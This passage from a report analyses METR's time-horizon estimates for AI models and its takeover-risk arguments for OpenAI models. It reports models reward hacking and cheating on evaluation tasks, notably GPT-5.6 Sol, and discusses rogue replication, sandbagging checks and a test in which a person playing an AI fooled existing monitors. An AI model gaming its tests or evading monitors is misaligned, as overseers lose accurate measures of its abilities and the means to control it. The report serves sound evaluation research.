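| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

All the new estimates in the table lie within the old intervals. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, because more long tasks now constrained the curve. But the doubling time implied by comparing Claude 3.7 and o3 changed again, from 67 days to about 50, although neither model had changed.

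The switch from Vivaria to Inspect, the new software, accounts for some of the differences. When METR reran the original tasks in Inspect, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Some of this is random variation between runs, but o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was nearly the same in both programs, at 116 and 119 minutes, so most of its overall rise comes from the new tasks.

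The revision also made recent progress look faster. The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, as estimates for GPT-4 went down and those for newer models went up. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

The narrower intervals leave out errors in task length, which the new tasks made more important. People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR estimated the length of the rest. In its March 2026 note, METR found that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The January note acknowledges that if METR systematically misjudged the length of long tasks, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. By METR's rough calculation, errors in task length had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5.

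METR made its last revision on March 3, 2026, when it corrected a mistaken penalty that had flattened its curves. The flattening had lengthened strong models' 50% horizons. For example, if a model succeeds on 77% of half-hour tasks, a curve through that point with a slope of 0.6 falls to 50% at about 225 minutes, while one with a slope of 0.55 falls to 50% at about 270 minutes, which is 20% longer. The same flattening shortens the horizons of weak models, which fail most tasks.

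METR removed the effect by making the data count 10,000 times as much relative to the penalty. The January figures in the table don't include this correction, which METR reports lowers estimates for recent models by at most 20%. A 20% cut would lower the Opus 4.5 estimate from 5 hours 20 minutes to 4 hours 16 minutes, about half an hour below the December estimate and well inside both confidence intervals.

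## GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: from a time horizon to a judgment of risk

In its reports on GPT-5 (August 7, 2025) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 19, 2025), METR used the time horizon as a premise in an argument about catastrophic risk. Wide confidence intervals matter less here than in comparing models, because METR only had to show that even a high estimate of the horizon, projected months ahead, was too short for OpenAI's models to be dangerous.

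METR considered two dangers it regards as precursors to a takeover by AI systems. The first is AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or sets off similarly rapid progress in some other way. The second is rogue replication, in which AI systems obtain the resources they need to run without humans and evade attempts to shut them down. METR reasoned that if models could do neither, the overall risk of a takeover was probably low. The November report did not cover misuse by people, and it mostly excluded sabotage by a model inside the company that develops it.

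GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes. METR concluded that further "incremental" development was unlikely to lead to either danger. "Incremental" meant an improvement no bigger than that from o3 to GPT-5, with no risky changes in the model's architecture or what it could access. This reasoning was somewhat circular, because it assumed a limit on progress instead of estimating one. METR acknowledged the problem in November and asked instead what OpenAI could reach within six months.

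### Measuring GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (95% confidence interval 75 to 350 minutes) and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes (9 to 80). The 50% estimate lay between the predictions of the seven-month trend and the faster recent one. This mattered because the rest of the argument assumed that OpenAI's models would stay on trend. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had used, but the model's performance improved little beyond 5 million.

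The report's task counts don't add up. It mentions 90 HCAST tasks and 170 tasks in all, but 90 HCAST tasks, the usual seven from RE-Bench and 66 from SWAA total only 163. The March paper reached 170 with 97 HCAST tasks. METR may have subtracted the seven tasks it considered faulty, or the 90 may be a mistake.

METR also had little time for its final measurements. It received a first version of the model on November 4, but OpenAI warned on November 12 that a bug might have affected the version under test. METR then collected its main results again and sent OpenAI a draft on November 14. The report includes 385 runs on HCAST and RE-Bench, or about four per task, half as many as in March.

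### Sensitivity checks

METR then looked for ways in which it might have badly underestimated the model.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min |
| Count 14 reward-hacking runs as successes | about 3 h 50 min | upper end about 10 h |
| Remove seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min | not given |
| Make both changes | about 5 h 15 min | 2 h to 17.4 h |
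| Use OpenAI's Codex scaffold | under 1 h | not given |
| Use a simple scaffold with autocompaction | shorter than the main result | not given |
| Composite agent, all tasks | about 10 h | not given |
| Composite agent, without the seven faulty tasks | 15 h 35 min | not given |

METR used a monitor built on GPT-5 to find reward hacking, and it flagged 27 runs. Reviewers confirmed 14 of them and counted those as failures. These 14 runs, fewer than 4% of the total, account for a difference of about 40% in the horizon.

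METR found the seven faulty tasks by reading failed runs from an earlier version of the model. Some tasks required tools that the agent lacked, and others had ambiguous instructions. Because METR examined only failures, this check was bound to favor the model. Removing the tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by the same 28%, so the comparison between the two models did not change.

The scaffold results are rougher because METR could not run the alternative scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. METR suspected that Codex, OpenAI's own program for coding agents, was better suited to other kinds of work. Autocompaction shortens the record of an agent's earlier steps when that record grows too long.

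METR constructed a hypothetical composite agent by taking, for each task, the results of whichever model had done best, to see how long a horizon the task suite could measure. The composite's ten-hour horizon is inflated, because this method selects lucky runs after the fact and may include cheating.

### The six-month projection

METR projected the horizon forward in three steps:

1. It resampled its data with the hierarchical bootstrap. Each sample gave a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a 50% horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
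2. It extended the growth from that horizon, but dated the starting point 60 days earlier, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in-house before the release. By any later date, growth had therefore had 60 more days to run.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, a value that only one sample in 40 exceeded.

This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed most other ways of projecting the trend would stay below 20 hours, and used 20 hours as its upper bound.

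By a rough calculation, much of the margin came from uncertainty about the current model and did not require unusually fast progress. The shifted starting date is 207 days before mid-April. To grow from 2 hours 42 minutes to 13 hours 25 minutes in that time, the horizon would have to double every 90 days. But if it started at 5 hours 50 minutes, the top of the confidence interval, doubling every 172 days would be enough. The 60-day shift by itself lengthens the projected horizon by about 40% if horizons double every four months, and by about 20% if they double every seven.

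However, the projection started from METR's main estimate, and the sensitivity checks matter more here than METR acknowledged. Scoring cheating runs as failures can understate a model's ability, as it may have done with o3, so counting them as successes is safer when setting an upper limit. METR's estimate rose to 5 hours 15 minutes after it made both changes. If the projection rose in the same proportion, it would reach about 26 hours, well above the 20-hour bound.

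### Why METR considered 20 hours too short

A model with a 50% time horizon of 20 hours would still fail about half the time on tasks of that length. METR gave examples of tasks that it thought would take an expert more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it, or writing a program that tells people when and where to stargaze. It had very few tasks this long, and some of its examples were hypothetical. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at the stargazing program and all five at a text-based adventure game, as GPT-5 had. An earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made three of the five attempts at each task.

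METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, or five hours. This estimate was generous, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. Even with a five-hour 80% horizon, agents would fail more than one time in five on tasks that take a person a day.

Such unreliability limits how much AI can speed up research. For work to go ten times as fast, people can spend at most a tenth of the original time on the parts they still do themselves. METR thought reviewing, correcting and understanding an AI's code would take more than that, at least in some areas, even if the AI wrote the code instantly. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require nearly full automation of engineering with very little oversight.

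METR expected that rogue replication would require agents to reliably carry out much more complex operations while law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams tried to stop them. It concluded that OpenAI agents that stayed on trend would pose a very low takeover risk over the next six months.

METR did not say how long a horizon would have to be to pose either danger. It based the projection on data but relied on judgment to conclude that 20 hours was too short. Readers who think less reliable agents could transform research have no calculation to check that conclusion against.

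### What METR took on trust

The argument fails if the model's real ability was far greater than the measurements showed. With GPT-5, METR had introduced a checklist of questions for OpenAI, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said that it had shared any technique known to drastically improve performance, and that the results were what it expected given the computing power used in training. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them.

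METR itself looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning, and found no sign of it. But only 31 of the transcripts came from RE-Bench, 11 of those from an earlier version of the model, and none came from HCAST. The check also relied partly on OpenAI, since a model trained to hide its intentions might not reveal them in its reasoning.

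METR also supported the 20-hour bound with confidential information from OpenAI that readers cannot assess, although it had chosen the 60-day shift before it had any information from the company. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report, though METR says it did not change its conclusions because of the review.

### How the projection turned out

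METR's later estimates for OpenAI's models stayed well below the projection. On the larger task suite of Time Horizon 1.1, the 50% horizon is 6 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5.2 (December 2025), 6 hours 30 minutes for GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) and 5 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.4 (March 2026).

The new suite also raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 57 minutes, so a fair test has to raise the projection in the same proportion, from 13 hours 25 minutes to about 19.6 hours (13.4 × 237 / 162). The best OpenAI model reached a third of that. METR's correction of March 2026 doesn't affect this conclusion, since it could only lower figures that don't already include it.

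OpenAI's progress was closer to the older trend, in which time horizons double every seven months, than to the faster one, in which they double every four. From a time horizon of 3 hours 57 minutes in November, the older trend gives about 6.4 hours by mid-April and the faster one gives about 9 hours.

This is only modest support for METR's method. A limit at the 97.5th percentile should hold nearly every time, so holding once is weak evidence that METR set it well. METR had published no horizon for GPT-5.5 by its May 2026 update, and the estimates do not cover models that OpenAI used only internally. The estimates also depend on how cheating is treated. An AI-generated news item credited to Smith puts GPT-5.4's horizon at 13 hours if reward hacks count as successes, more than twice the standard figure.

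The projection would have looked much less cautious as a forecast for the whole industry. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, Cotra considered those forecasts for software engineering much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

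Claude Mythos Preview, from April, probably had a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is above METR's original worst case and not far below the adjusted one. The suite cannot show whether the model also passed 20 hours, because measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. These results do not contradict METR's report, which based its growth rates on OpenAI's models alone, but the projection could not be used to predict what other companies might build.

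### Whether benchmarks overstate real-world ability

METR treated its benchmark results as a rough upper limit on what agents could do in practice. Its main evidence was a trial in early 2025 in which experienced open-source developers gained little or no productivity from AI, even on short tasks, although the models of the time had 50% horizons of about an hour. METR also noted that agents able to solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party.

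METR adds on its results page that agents perform substantially worse when it scores their work holistically rather than with an algorithm. A program that passes its tests may still be unfit to use.

This evidence is more convincing for rogue replication than for AI research. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The tasks in its suite resemble the daily work of an AI company much more than they resemble running a criminal business. The developer trial is relevant to research, but its result may have been out of date by November, because horizons had roughly tripled between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

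Later evidence still shows a gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Those horizons come from converting scores on a separate capabilities index, not from direct measurement by METR, so the exact ratios depend on that conversion.

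Better models now make a measurable difference to research work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two AI models, so it does not show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

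### Risk assessment in 2026

By mid-2026, METR could no longer rely on a short time horizon to show that a leading model was safe, partly because of the suite's 16-hour limit and partly because models cheated. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found a higher rate of detected cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold.

R&D World reports time horizons for Sol of 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if METR discards them, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. Counting them as successes instead of failures raises Sol's horizon by a factor of about 24, compared with 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR did not consider any of the Sol figures robust.

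METR now proposes to study what happens inside AI companies more directly. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists three subjects: misaligned behavior in internal incidents, whether agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is accelerating the development of new AI. The *June 2026 progress report* describes a test of the second, in which a researcher playing the part of an AI model disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do this undetected.

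METR examined the third subject at Anthropic in the fall. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

A doubling is far short of the tenfold speed-up that METR had considered in 2025, but the comparison is loose. The tenfold threshold referred to the speed of researchers, and making researchers ten times faster does not necessarily make progress ten times faster. Outsiders also still cannot check much of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

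METR still uses the time horizon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's November evaluations of public models and concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast but becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the updated chart includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

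METR also added open-ended tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on these than on coding. Newsroom America reports that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.
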